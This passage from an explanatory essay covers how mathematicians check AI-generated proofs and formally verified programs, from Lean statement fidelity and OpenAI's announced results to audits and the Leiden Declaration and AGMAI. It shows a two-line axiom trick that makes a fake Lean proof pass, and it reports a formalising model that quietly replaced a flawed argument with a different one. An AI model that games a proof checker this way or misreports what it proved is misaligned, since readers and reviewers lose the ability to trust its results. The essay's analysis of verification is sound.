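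Even so, anyone who reads AI-generated proofs as if people had written them is likely to look for errors in the wrong places. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult ones. The UCLA harness's solution to Problem 9, for example, explains that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8, which the referees found generally lucid and readable, treats easy material at length and then covers the main argument in a single vague paragraph. Tao counts unusual care as natural friction in a human proof, but in these solutions it often marks the safest passages. A reader who spends her time on those passages will miss the error, like the reader of the invented 40-step proof whose marks no longer showed where the mistakes were.

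A specialist can distrust any central step that seems too short. Several referees evidently did so, but they knew which steps were central. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 labeled the crucial property the "key point", but the editors still judged that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake. Someone from another field could have caught the invented theorem in Problem 4 by opening Guth's paper and finding that it wasn't there. The same check would have been less useful for Problem 5, because it would have turned up a real result that looked very much like the one the proof needed.

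## What does a formally checked proof or program still leave to the reader?

The kernel of a proof assistant checks every inference by the same rules, whether it is routine or hard, so the reader doesn't have to search for a wrong step. Polished prose doesn't affect the result. But the kernel only establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file. For both proofs and verified programs, a person still has to decide whether those axioms are acceptable and whether the statement means what its author says it means.

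### How far to trust the computer

Hales and colleagues consider a proof in HOL Light more reliable, by orders of magnitude, than one that has only been through peer review. The remaining doubts about the computer itself are easy to reduce. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, recall that early Pentium processors made mistakes in certain divisions, and they quote Kevin Buzzard's reply to such worries: "you can choose your level of paranoia". Someone who distrusts one computer or kernel can run the check on another. At least three groups checked the whole of Flyspeck, and Mark Adams rechecked the main part in a different proof assistant. But they all checked the same formal statement, so none of these checks would have exposed a mistake in that statement.

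A careless or dishonest file can also pass. Tao warned in February 2026 that a Lean "certificate" may be worthless if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. For example, the file may add an axiom, as in this two-line "proof" of the Riemann Hypothesis:

```lean
axiom shortcut : False
theorem riemann : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut.elim
```

The first line assumes a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel rightly accepts the second line. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list would include `shortcut` alongside the three standard axioms.

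Tao also mentions malicious metaprogramming. Lean users can write programs that extend Lean, for instance with new notation, so a malicious file could change what a familiar symbol means. A tool called Comparator guards against both tricks. The person checking the proof supplies the statement in a separate file, and Comparator confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement from the permitted axioms, but it doesn't check whether the statement is the right one.

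### One constant for each packing, or one for all

Klowden and Tao illustrate the problem of statement fidelity with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Number theorists take for granted that the natural numbers start at 1 here, but in Lean they start at 0, so 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution. An AI system could therefore produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false.

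Mistakes with quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there is", can be hard to see. "Every lock has a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "there is a key that opens every lock", though the two use much the same words. The order of the quantifiers also matters in the formal Kepler theorem, which has an error term cr². Hales's team proved that for every packing there is a c that works for every r ≥ 1. A stronger theorem would have a single c that works for every packing and every r ≥ 1.

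Either version implies the Kepler conjecture, which is about infinite packings, because the error becomes negligible in large spheres whatever the value of c. The two versions differ for finite packings. If a packing has only 500 balls, no sphere contains more than 500 centres, so c = 500 makes the inequality trivially true. The version with a constant for each packing therefore gives no bound on how many balls fit into a particular container.

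Scharf (2017), in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, wanted a bound for finite packings and reworked the proofs to get a single constant. Hales gives its value as 24,373 and says it isn't the best possible. The stronger theorem therefore applies to finite packings, but with this value it is useful only for enormous ones, because the bound on density drops below 100 per cent only when the container is about 94,000 times as wide as a ball.

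Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, call Flyspeck's formal theorem the clearest documented case of a formal statement whose quantifiers differ from the intended ones. That is unfair, because Hales and colleagues wrote in their official account that they had formalised only the weaker statement, which is strong enough for the Kepler conjecture. But a reader who cited the formal theorem for the number of equal spheres that fit in a finite container would be mistaken.

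### Trust, readers and an endless translation

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They thought formal verifications of programs could never earn the same trust, because they are too long and unreadable for anyone to put them through this process. Kallel and El Louadi think this argument still holds despite the success of proof assistants, because a check that nobody reads doesn't give people a reason to believe what the theorem is supposed to mean.

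The Kepler conjecture is a strong counterexample to what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued about inferences. The referees couldn't certify the original proof, while formalisation exposed hundreds of small errors. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were closer to the truth about definitions. Thousands of proofs in Mathlib rely on its definition of a prime number, so if that definition were wrong, somebody would soon have failed to prove an obvious fact about primes. A definition that an author writes for one theorem hasn't been tested in this way.

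James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A formal proof establishes relations between formal objects, but a program runs on a physical machine, and no derivation can show that the machine behaves as its formal description says. Kallel and El Louadi apply this argument to mathematics, with the informal question in place of the machine. Suppose we want to prove mechanically that a formal statement S faithfully renders an informal question Q. The proof assistant can only compare S with something formal, so we need a formal version of Q, S′. But then we have to ask whether S′ faithfully renders Q, and any further translation raises the same question. The regress ends when a person reads some formal statement and judges that it means Q.

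Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no tool can perform this judgement. Because of the regress, a formal proof can't replace it entirely, but machines can make it easier in several ways.

A machine can test a statement on cases where people already know the answer. A search for small solutions would have exposed the mistranslation of Fermat's Last Theorem in a fraction of a second. If an author writes her own definition of "even", Lean can prove that 4 satisfies it and 7 doesn't. Better still, Lean can prove that her definition is equivalent to Mathlib's.

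Two people can also translate the same question separately and use Lean to prove that their statements are equivalent. If each of them independently gets one statement in ten wrong, they are both wrong only one time in a hundred, and a mistake goes undetected only if both statements are wrong in the same way. This calculation doesn't hold if the translators tend to make the same mistakes, as two copies of one AI system might.

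Finally, the regress arises only if the comparison has to be a formal proof. A language model can compare an English sentence with a Lean statement directly, much as a human reader would. Its judgment may be wrong, so it is evidence rather than proof, but it can leave a person less to check by pointing out definitions that look suspicious.

Lean's public benchmark for AI formalisation already divides the work between human reviewers and software. Reviewers look carefully at each new problem before accepting it, and its statement should mostly use definitions already in Mathlib. A program called Comparator then checks the submitted solutions.

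### Ten theorems and 218 definitions

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The company takes responsibility for the correctness of the solutions.

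Kallel, a strategy consultant, and El Louadi, who works at a management institute in Tunis, measured the published files without judging the mathematics. They describe the release as unusually conscientious. It leaves no step unproved, relies only on the three standard axioms, and is ready to check with Comparator. OpenAI also put the statements in separate files from the proofs. The proofs are 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so a reader who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statements, about one part in 380 of the Lean code. The statement that refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture is 223 lines long, and Kallel and El Louadi think the right reader could work through it in an afternoon.

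This is the best argument for giving AI-written proofs a formal version. The figure of 380 probably exaggerates the time saved, because without Lean the referees would have read the manuscripts, not 20.6 megabytes of code. But an error in a manuscript could be anywhere in it, while a mistake in the formal statement can only be in 223 lines or in the library definitions they use.

But those lines can be hard to judge. The twelve statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written for them. The file on spherical codes has 60 definitions for four theorems. The one on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40, including its own versions of a Turing machine and of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The theorem is that the problem is hard in a precise sense, and if the file's definition of NP were wrong, the theorem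 would have a different meaning. The statement about Ramsey numbers needs only three new definitions.

Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that counting definitions gives a harmless abbreviation the same weight as a reconstruction of complexity theory. They also point out that the repository labels the whole development "agent-reviewed". A specialist at OpenAI may have read the statements, but OpenAI didn't claim so in the repository.

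### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A group is a mathematical structure that describes symmetries, and every group has an associated object called its von Neumann algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that for certain infinite groups, the algebra determines the group. Two different groups of the right type with the same algebra would refute this. OpenAI claimed to have found an infinite family of such groups.

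Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that these groups did not satisfy the required infinite conjugacy class condition, under which every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates (roughly, versions of itself seen from elsewhere in the group). A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique. The institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Some people asked language models who was right and accepted the answer. Kallel and El Louadi report that after four weeks no qualified specialist had read the 223 lines and said publicly what they mean.

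Their own account suggests that formal checking could have settled this particular objection, although they treat the dispute as one it couldn't settle. They say the formal statement includes the infinite conjugacy class condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel accepted a proof that the groups satisfy it. How OpenAI's model constructed the groups doesn't matter, because any groups with the listed properties refute the conjecture. To sustain the objection, the critic would have had to find a wrong definition, an illegitimate axiom or a bug in the kernel. An error in the manuscript's argument would not have been enough, since the Lean proof might have avoided it.

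The kernel also doesn't check whether a formal condition matches the intended one. Groups of the right type must also have a property called (T), which concerns all the ways a group can act on certain infinite-dimensional spaces. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes, and the formal statement considers only spaces in the group's universe. A condition on fewer spaces is easier to satisfy, so a specialist has to confirm that the restriction makes no difference. Kallel and El Louadi present this as something to check, not as an error.

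Later work has made it much more likely that the conjecture is false. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report on a paper by S. Zhou that constructs two groups refuting it. The paper is independent of OpenAI's project, but Zhou disclosed help from an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Levent Alpöge said within a day that Anthropic's Claude Fable had solved five of the ten problems, including this one. Zhou's two groups don't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family, although the reference site MathWorld already states that claim as a result.

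### What the audit found

Sienicki and Sienicki's article, dated 10 September, covers all ten results. They examined 18 reports on individual chapters of OpenAI's manuscript and found that no confirmed error in a main result had survived discussion. Only one report covers the Connes chapter. It is favourable, and the requested changes are mainly to notation and exposition.

The reviewers express the most doubt about the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes. One asked for major revision because the analysis was too compressed to check independently, but neither found an error. The result on the closest vector problem has the best outside support, since a later paper by Z. Song claims a stronger theorem that would imply OpenAI's if the definitions match.

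A human objection to the chapter on quantum games was wrong. An auditor had apparently found a counterexample to one of the lemmas, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol. The symbol means the probability of failure with the bar and the probability of success without it, so the auditor had refuted a formula that wasn't in the manuscript.

The audit is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Its authors organised the project, contributed to some of the reports they assess, and used AI to help write the article, all of which they disclose. The 18 reports also differ in depth and don't come from 18 independent reviewers. They mostly examine the manuscripts, so they complement the kernel's check of the Lean files. A favourable report on a manuscript doesn't establish statement fidelity unless the reviewer also compared the manuscript with the Lean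 statement.

### When the paper and the Lean proof disagree

OpenAI published its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a prose paper with a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the paper and the Lean proof contain different arguments. They argue that the Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the paper is right, though they don't say it is wrong.

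In a small experiment, they gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof, it produced a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the result could conclude that her own argument was sound.

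An AI system that revises its translation of a proof until the kernel accepts it may end up with a different argument from the original. Any valid proof of the theorem counts as success, and if the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it.

One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper estimates the size of the solution to an auxiliary equation. It bounds the solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the equation's input. The corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it assumes more about the input and doesn't establish the paper's estimate.

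A reader can check the paper's reasoning by hand. The proof splits the input into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. With four extra derivatives, the size of each contribution falls at least as fast as 1/|k|⁴, but solving the equation costs a factor of about |k|, which leaves 1/|k|³. The number of grid points at a distance of about n from the centre is proportional to n. The total is therefore at most a constant times

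$$\sum_{n \ge 1} n \cdot \frac{1}{n^3} = \sum_{n \ge 1} \frac{1}{n^2},$$

which is finite, as the estimate requires. The Lean proof adds up fourth powers instead of third powers, which is why it needs another derivative. So the paper's estimate seems to be right, but the reader learns this from the calculation and not from the kernel.

Bastounis and colleagues also describe an estimate of the fluid's pressure where the Lean proof uses different inequalities from the written proof and reaches a different bound. For each discrepancy, they asked GPT-6 Astra whether the passage matched its formalisation, and it identified the differences in just over three minutes. The model helped them compare the text with its formalisation, but they had told it which passage worried them, and they describe their own manual checking as highly time-consuming.

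They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. No algorithm can do this for every program, but programmers can still prove that particular programs stop, and an AI system can likewise translate a particular paper correctly. The result rules out a translator that is guaranteed to work on every mathematical text, but it gives little indication of how often a good one would fail on the papers mathematicians actually write.

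The mismatch is unlikely to threaten the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. People who formalise proofs also change them. Hales distinguishes "scribes", who copy the original argument faithfully, from "revisionists", who overhaul it, and he counts himself a revisionist. But his team published the revised proof as a book and labelled its lemmas with random seven-letter codes that also appear in the formal proof, so readers can match each lemma in the book to its formal version.

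This matters most to someone who wants to learn from a proof. Henry Yuen's 2016 theorem was the starting point for OpenAI's result on quantum games. According to thezvi, Yuen presumed the new proof was correct because it had a Lean formalisation, but added, "I don't understand it yet." He thought he could check the calculations in perhaps an afternoon and still not know why anyone would have tried this approach. To find out, he will have to study the manuscript, whose steps may not be the ones Lean's kernel checked.

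### Verified programs and their specifications

The formal statement about a program is called a specification. At the online shop, the programmers could prove that for every possible value of `total`, the delivery charge is zero exactly when `total` is at least 50. That is much stronger than testing an order of exactly £50. But the proof would have succeeded even if the function was receiving the price before discount vouchers, because the specification doesn't cover where `total` comes from. Only a reviewer who knows what the shop wants would notice the omission.

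A program can also fail in parts that the proof doesn't cover. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, including the formally verified CompCert, on randomly generated C programs. Every compiler they tested translated at least one program wrongly. CompCert's wrong translations came from a part that its developers had not verified.

In another case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format, because the formal description of the processor left out the limit. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction. The proof was about a formal model that differed from the machine, which is the gap Fetzer described. The verified parts held up very well, though. After the developers fixed the faults, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong translations, a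 result no other compiler in the study matched.

Few teams had the time or money to write such proofs by hand, but AI systems are reducing the work required. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but only 27 per cent in Lean. These results predate AI-written Lean proofs millions of lines long, so current models probably do better. Writing the specification is a separate skill. In *VERINA*, another 2025 benchmark, the best model wrote specifications that were both sound and complete only about half the time.

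By early 2026, AI systems were also producing larger verified programs. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. This is a good specification because anyone can understand it, and a user who trusts it can know her files will survive without reading the code. But a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too, so somebody has to check separately that the files get smaller. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when the program receives a damaged or malicious file that it didn't compress itself.

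Soon afterwards, the researcher Kiran Gopinathan tested the program with a huge number of automatically generated inputs. He reported no memory errors in the verified code, but he found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. He also found that a malicious archive could crash the program because of a fault in the unverified code that reads archives. The theorem covered neither fault, and a user could have known they were possible only by asking what it left out.

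## How do mathematicians organise the checking of machine-written proofs?

Journal editors find referees for the papers they receive, but nobody has that job when an AI company announces a proof, so mathematicians have improvised. The outcome has depended mainly on whether anyone who knows the field wants to read the proof and whether the company lets them see it.

### Nine mathematicians and a short proof

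In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has nearly 2n. Erdős showed that a suitably rescaled grid has more than any fixed multiple of n once n is large enough. But he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture by constructing, for some fixed ε > 0, arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

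Erdős's grid corresponds to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these numbers with an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, then projected points from each system onto the plane. Number theorists had already used such sequences to construct codes and sphere packings, but apparently nobody had made them work for this problem.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presented a shorter version of the model's proof on the day the disproof was announced. The nine mathematicians who signed it (Kallel and El Louadi mistakenly count five) checked the argument and simplified it. The model's proof relied on several prime numbers behaving in a particular way, and the number of primes had to be balanced against other quantities. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that a single prime was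 enough. *Remarks* also names the earlier work behind the main ideas, which the model's paper had not cited properly.

OpenAI found these readers itself. Two of its researchers asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he writes that he was soon convinced. But Timothy Gowers says he lacks the background for a detailed assessment, so the nine signatures don't represent nine independent checks. The work also took longer than the date on the paper suggests. Litt must have had the proof for at least several days before the announcement, which came on a Wednesday, because he spent the weekend after his check thinking about variants.

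The digested proof is a few pages long for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks this made checking relatively smooth, and that people might have been less willing to put in the time if the proof had been a bit longer. Melanie Matchett Wood adds that we can't tell from a success like this one how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

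Other mathematicians took up the result almost immediately. The exponent in the nine authors' version exceeded 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin raised it to 1.014114 in a separate paper. Senger used the occasion to publish his own unfinished work from 2015 to 2021. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion that began the day after the announcement and a dataset of improved constructions from 6 June.

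*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal proof with 14,831 lines of Lean. The proof assumes two older theorems, which the researchers compared with their sources by hand. A second, independent formalisation has about 33,000 lines and assumes the same two theorems.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this case with the long dispute over OpenAI's August result on Connes's conjecture, which had no named human reviewer, and they attribute the difference to the readers. They are probably right, but OpenAI had an easier task in May because it needed readers for only one short proof on a famous problem, and many number theorists already knew the tools.

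### Proofs without a volunteer

Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, runs the Erdős problems database, where the unit distance problem is number 90. The site also holds the AI-generated proofs that, as Tao reported in August, no expert had volunteered to check. Bloom can't oblige anybody to read the submissions he lists. Many of the problems are much less famous than the unit distance problem, and a specialist gains little by confirming a stranger's solution to one, especially if the stranger can't answer questions about it.

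Some people who use AI on these problems do the checking themselves. *Counterexamples to a dimension-free variant of Erdős's diameter conjecture for separated distances* (2026) deals with problem 670 on the site. Its author used GPT-5.4 Pro in the exploratory work that led to the construction, and AI tools again for the Lean formalisation. He then independently verified every argument and took full responsibility for the paper. The Lean proof did not settle what Erdős's question meant, and he thanks Bloom for discussing the quantifiers in its wording.

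Acuaviva and Acuaviva organised their work in Banach space theory in much the same way, but without formal proofs. Two other specialists proposed four of their five main problems, ChatGPT found the arguments, and the Acuavivas checked and rewrote them. They published the original AI outputs with their own text, so readers can see what they changed. This arrangement protects other people from unchecked proofs, but it loses most of the speed that AI offers because it produces only as many proofs as its organisers can read.

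### Five physicists and 1,147 pages

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe forces between elementary particles, and its predictions match experiments, but mathematicians want to know whether it is a well-defined mathematical object. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for proving that the theory is well defined and has a "mass gap", which roughly means that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

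According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI kept the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. OpenAI published the model's output for two other results it announced the same day.

A careful private reading seems sensible, since OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a wrong sign less than three weeks earlier. But OpenAI announced the result before the committee had finished, so newspapers could report it while nobody outside the committee could check it. In May, the company had waited until its readers finished before announcing the unit distance result.

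In November the committee released the Lean code with a validation and an assessment of the result. It held back the long written explanation, and its members planned to understand it and explain it themselves. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations from the code, so withholding the document no longer gave the committee much control over how people learned about the proof.

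The release also drew an objection about what OpenAI had proved. In the official description of the prize problem, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten exclude what they call weak existence, or compactness, unless the solver also establishes properties of the resulting theory, such as the mass gap.

The numbers 0, 1, 0, 1, … never settle on one value, but because they all lie between 0 and 1, a compactness theorem guarantees that we can choose a subsequence that does. The theorem doesn't determine whether that subsequence converges to 0 or to 1. Physicists define approximate versions of Yang–Mills theory on finer and finer grids, and a compactness argument can likewise show that some of these approximations converge, without showing that the limit behaves as a physical theory should.

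The objection is that OpenAI's proof is of this kind, although the company described the result as part of the prize problem. If so, the proof may be valid and still not solve the existence half of the problem. Rerunning Lean can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the theorem needs to contain. Mathematicians who know the prize problem can compare its text with the Lean statement. They could not do this while the committee kept everything private.

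### The Leiden Declaration

Several groups have proposed general rules so that checking depends less on who happens to be interested. A 16-person working group that grew out of a conference in Leiden published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The working group asks authors to state which tools they used, give precise references, and supply formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Human authors alone remain responsible for the argument's correctness and for citing earlier work. Professional organisations might go further and require a human-written description of the central arguments or an outside review before submission. Press releases and blog posts may accompany a result but can't replace peer review.

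OpenAI's readers in May would have benefited from better references, and the sloppy citations in First Proof show that the problem wasn't isolated. But the disclosure rule works only if authors are honest, and they may have reasons not to be. Jason Rute, who works on AI and theorem proving, recalls meeting a PhD in 2025 who had got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and didn't want to admit it because he feared people would look down on him. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) warn that blanket bans could lead people to hide their use of AI. Treating people harshly when they disclose it could have a similar effect.

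In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman appreciates much of the declaration but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve mathematical culture than mathematical values. This distinction is useful because a working group that values understanding could, for example, require somebody to explain each result clearly without requiring the explanation to appear in a traditional journal.

The working group also recognises that mathematicians have no established role in companies' decisions. It calls on mathematicians who work with companies to meet the standards they expect of colleagues, but it can't make a company meet those standards.

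### The advisory group and OpenAI's October release

Mathematicians tried to influence OpenAI more directly in September, after the company approached some of them about an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI says its nine members are unpaid and have no decision-making power at any company. They include Gowers and Wood, who had worked on the unit distance paper, and Witten.

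In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that AGMAI's members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He adds that they want to represent the mathematical community's interests but "may end up doing a terrible job at it".

The advisory group's immediate task was to advise on a release OpenAI was preparing. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, had claimed more than 100 solutions to long-standing problems but gave no details of them. The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies.

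In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, released on 29 September 2026, AGMAI first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other researchers can't use. It restated the norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It also said that companies that produce significant results anyway should release them responsibly. According to Alonso's summary in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), the detailed advice is to use independent repositories, be fully open about how the model produced the results, fund grants or conferences to study the results through outside non-profit institutions, and give mathematicians fair access to the technology.

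OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on the group's advice. It followed some of that advice. International Business Times reports that the company released summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, along with a procedure for revising and citing the papers. But it put the papers in its own GitHub repository and had found the results with a model that nobody outside the company could use, which went against the group's opening request. Paying others to study the results would take more than a week to arrange, so the release date alone can't show whether OpenAI will do it.

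The advisory group left it to the mathematical community to judge how well OpenAI had followed the recommendations. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, issued a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. It accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. According to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026), critics also objected that OpenAI had ignored the group's advice while using the group to establish its own legitimacy, and any adviser without a veto can be used this way.

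The opening request also has a drawback. The unit distance counterexample came from an internal model, so a company that followed the request would not have found it in May. Mathematicians might have found it themselves once a strong enough model was public, and they would then have understood it from the start. Capucci (2026) likes the advice partly for this reason and highlights the group's remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving everyone equal access to their best models.

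### Should AI-written proofs have to be formal?

Emily Riehl, a mathematician who also works on formalisation, had suggested a stricter rule the year before, that mathematicians should not accept AI-generated mathematical text as a proof until somebody has formalised it. The suggestion comes from the last slide of one of her talks, which Buzzard (2025) posted in *Discussion*, a thread on the Lean users' forum.

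Riehl explained in the debate that she meant to set a higher standard than the one for human proofs. A human author usually has more evidence for a theorem than appears in the paper. If an argument is missing, the author can often supply it. Even when the written proof contains a mistake, the theorem is often true. A reader can't assume either about AI-generated text.

Timothy Chow replied that proofs can't be divided cleanly into human and AI-generated ones. He had served on a prize committee that honoured a proof even though it depended on a Mathematica notebook. To run the notebook, he needed a paid licence and a missing component, which he had to request from one of the authors. People had written the paper, but they couldn't have completed the proof without a computer, and it isn't obvious which standard the proof would have to meet under Riehl's rule.

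Chow also thought the rule would encourage people to lie. If an author who admits using a language model faces "months of hard labor" with a proof assistant, while one who says nothing can publish straight away, most people will say nothing. Rute asked about an author who got a proof from an AI system but understands every step. He feared that if she couldn't publish, her proof would survive only as folklore.

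Formalising has become much less work since that discussion in November 2025, at least for those with access to the best systems. The pipeline in *Beyond the Library*, for example, produced 5,713 lines of Lean for a recent proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks. This weakens Chow's argument about months of labour, but not his point about where to draw the line.

Tao suggested a compromise in the same thread. An author could formalise one particularly intricate part of a proof and justify the lemmas it relies on by citing earlier papers. Riehl agreed that this makes sense in many cases. Similarly, both formalisations of the unit distance proof assumed two older theorems instead of proving them. A referee then has to check that the formal versions of those theorems match the published ones, which is far less work than checking the whole argument.

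Riehl's rule would have held back the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October, since none of them had a Lean proof. It would not have helped with the Yang–Mills dispute, where the Lean code exists but people disagree about what the theorem amounts to. Alfes and colleagues hold that, in principle, the requirements for correctness should be the same whatever tool an author used. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October took a milder view than Riehl. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the construction of shared libraries.

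### A talk for experts

Tao's rule of thumb is that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they are able to give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a kernel has accepted it, because he sees solving and verifying as only the first two of five goals.

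Mathematicians already give such talks after a major result, and colleagues in the audience ask questions. An hour of questions takes the experts much less time than reading a long manuscript, and it gives them a reason to start or stop reading it. The submitters on the Erdős site who said they weren't qualified to judge their own proofs would know at once that they didn't meet the standard.

A good talk doesn't show that the proof is right. Hales understood his Kepler proof better than anyone and still missed an error in it, so the rule can only supplement verification. The rule also depends on someone judging the talk, and a speaker who is nervous or using a foreign language may understand a proof better than she can present it.

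The more serious drawback is delay. Under Tao's rule, Levent Alpöge might have had to hold back his formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis until he had mastered more of the mathematics around it. One solution would be to store proofs before publishing them. Tao's list of new projects includes Palomar, a registry of formalised proofs. A proof could go there as soon as a kernel has accepted it, and into a journal once someone can explain it. People who only needed the theorem wouldn't have to wait, and the author would still have a reason to learn the proof.

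### What journals and archives do

Journals have mostly started with disclosure. The Leiden working group reports that many journals, publishers and professional organisations already have guidelines on declaring the use of automated tools, and it wants mathematical societies to take the lead on further rules for authors and reviewers. A referee can learn from a declaration of AI use that she may need to read differently, but not whether the author checked the proof.

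Tao thinks journals could also use AI to filter submissions, much as they now use software to detect plagiarism. A filter could flag inadequate verification, missing credit or an incoherent explanation before an editor looks for referees. He acknowledges that this would be controversial, and he doesn't believe journals can do without human referees. A filter for coherence seems the least promising part of the idea, because current AI systems write fluently even when the mathematics is wrong. A filter that looked up each quoted theorem in its source would be more useful, because First Proof's referees found citations they couldn't trace.

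Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, an online archive, before a journal accepts them. In November 2025 Chow wrote that arXiv's computer science section had recently begun to reject review articles and position papers because language models make them too easy to write. The rule covers types of paper that usually contain no proofs, so it barely affects AI-generated mathematics. Chow noted that proof assistants can't help with such papers.

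Hexagon, a new archive for mathematics, accepts work of all kinds, including work that arXiv might not take, provided that contributors believe in good faith that it is correct and interesting and have tried to cite earlier research. This gives AI-generated proofs a stable place where people can find and cite them. But a contributor can sincerely believe that a proof is correct without being able to follow it, so readers still have to work out whether anyone has checked it.

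### Seventeen years of reading

All these arrangements need expert time. Suppose that one expert needs 40 hours to check an average manuscript from OpenAI's October release. The 722 manuscripts then require

$$722 \times 40 = 28{,}880 \text{ hours},$$

which is about 17 years of full-time work at 1,700 hours a year. The 40 hours are an assumption. The unit distance proof took Litt much less, while the Kepler referees gave up after about four years. Other assumptions give quite different totals:

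| What the experts read | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| All 722 manuscripts, 10 hours each | 7,220 | 4 |
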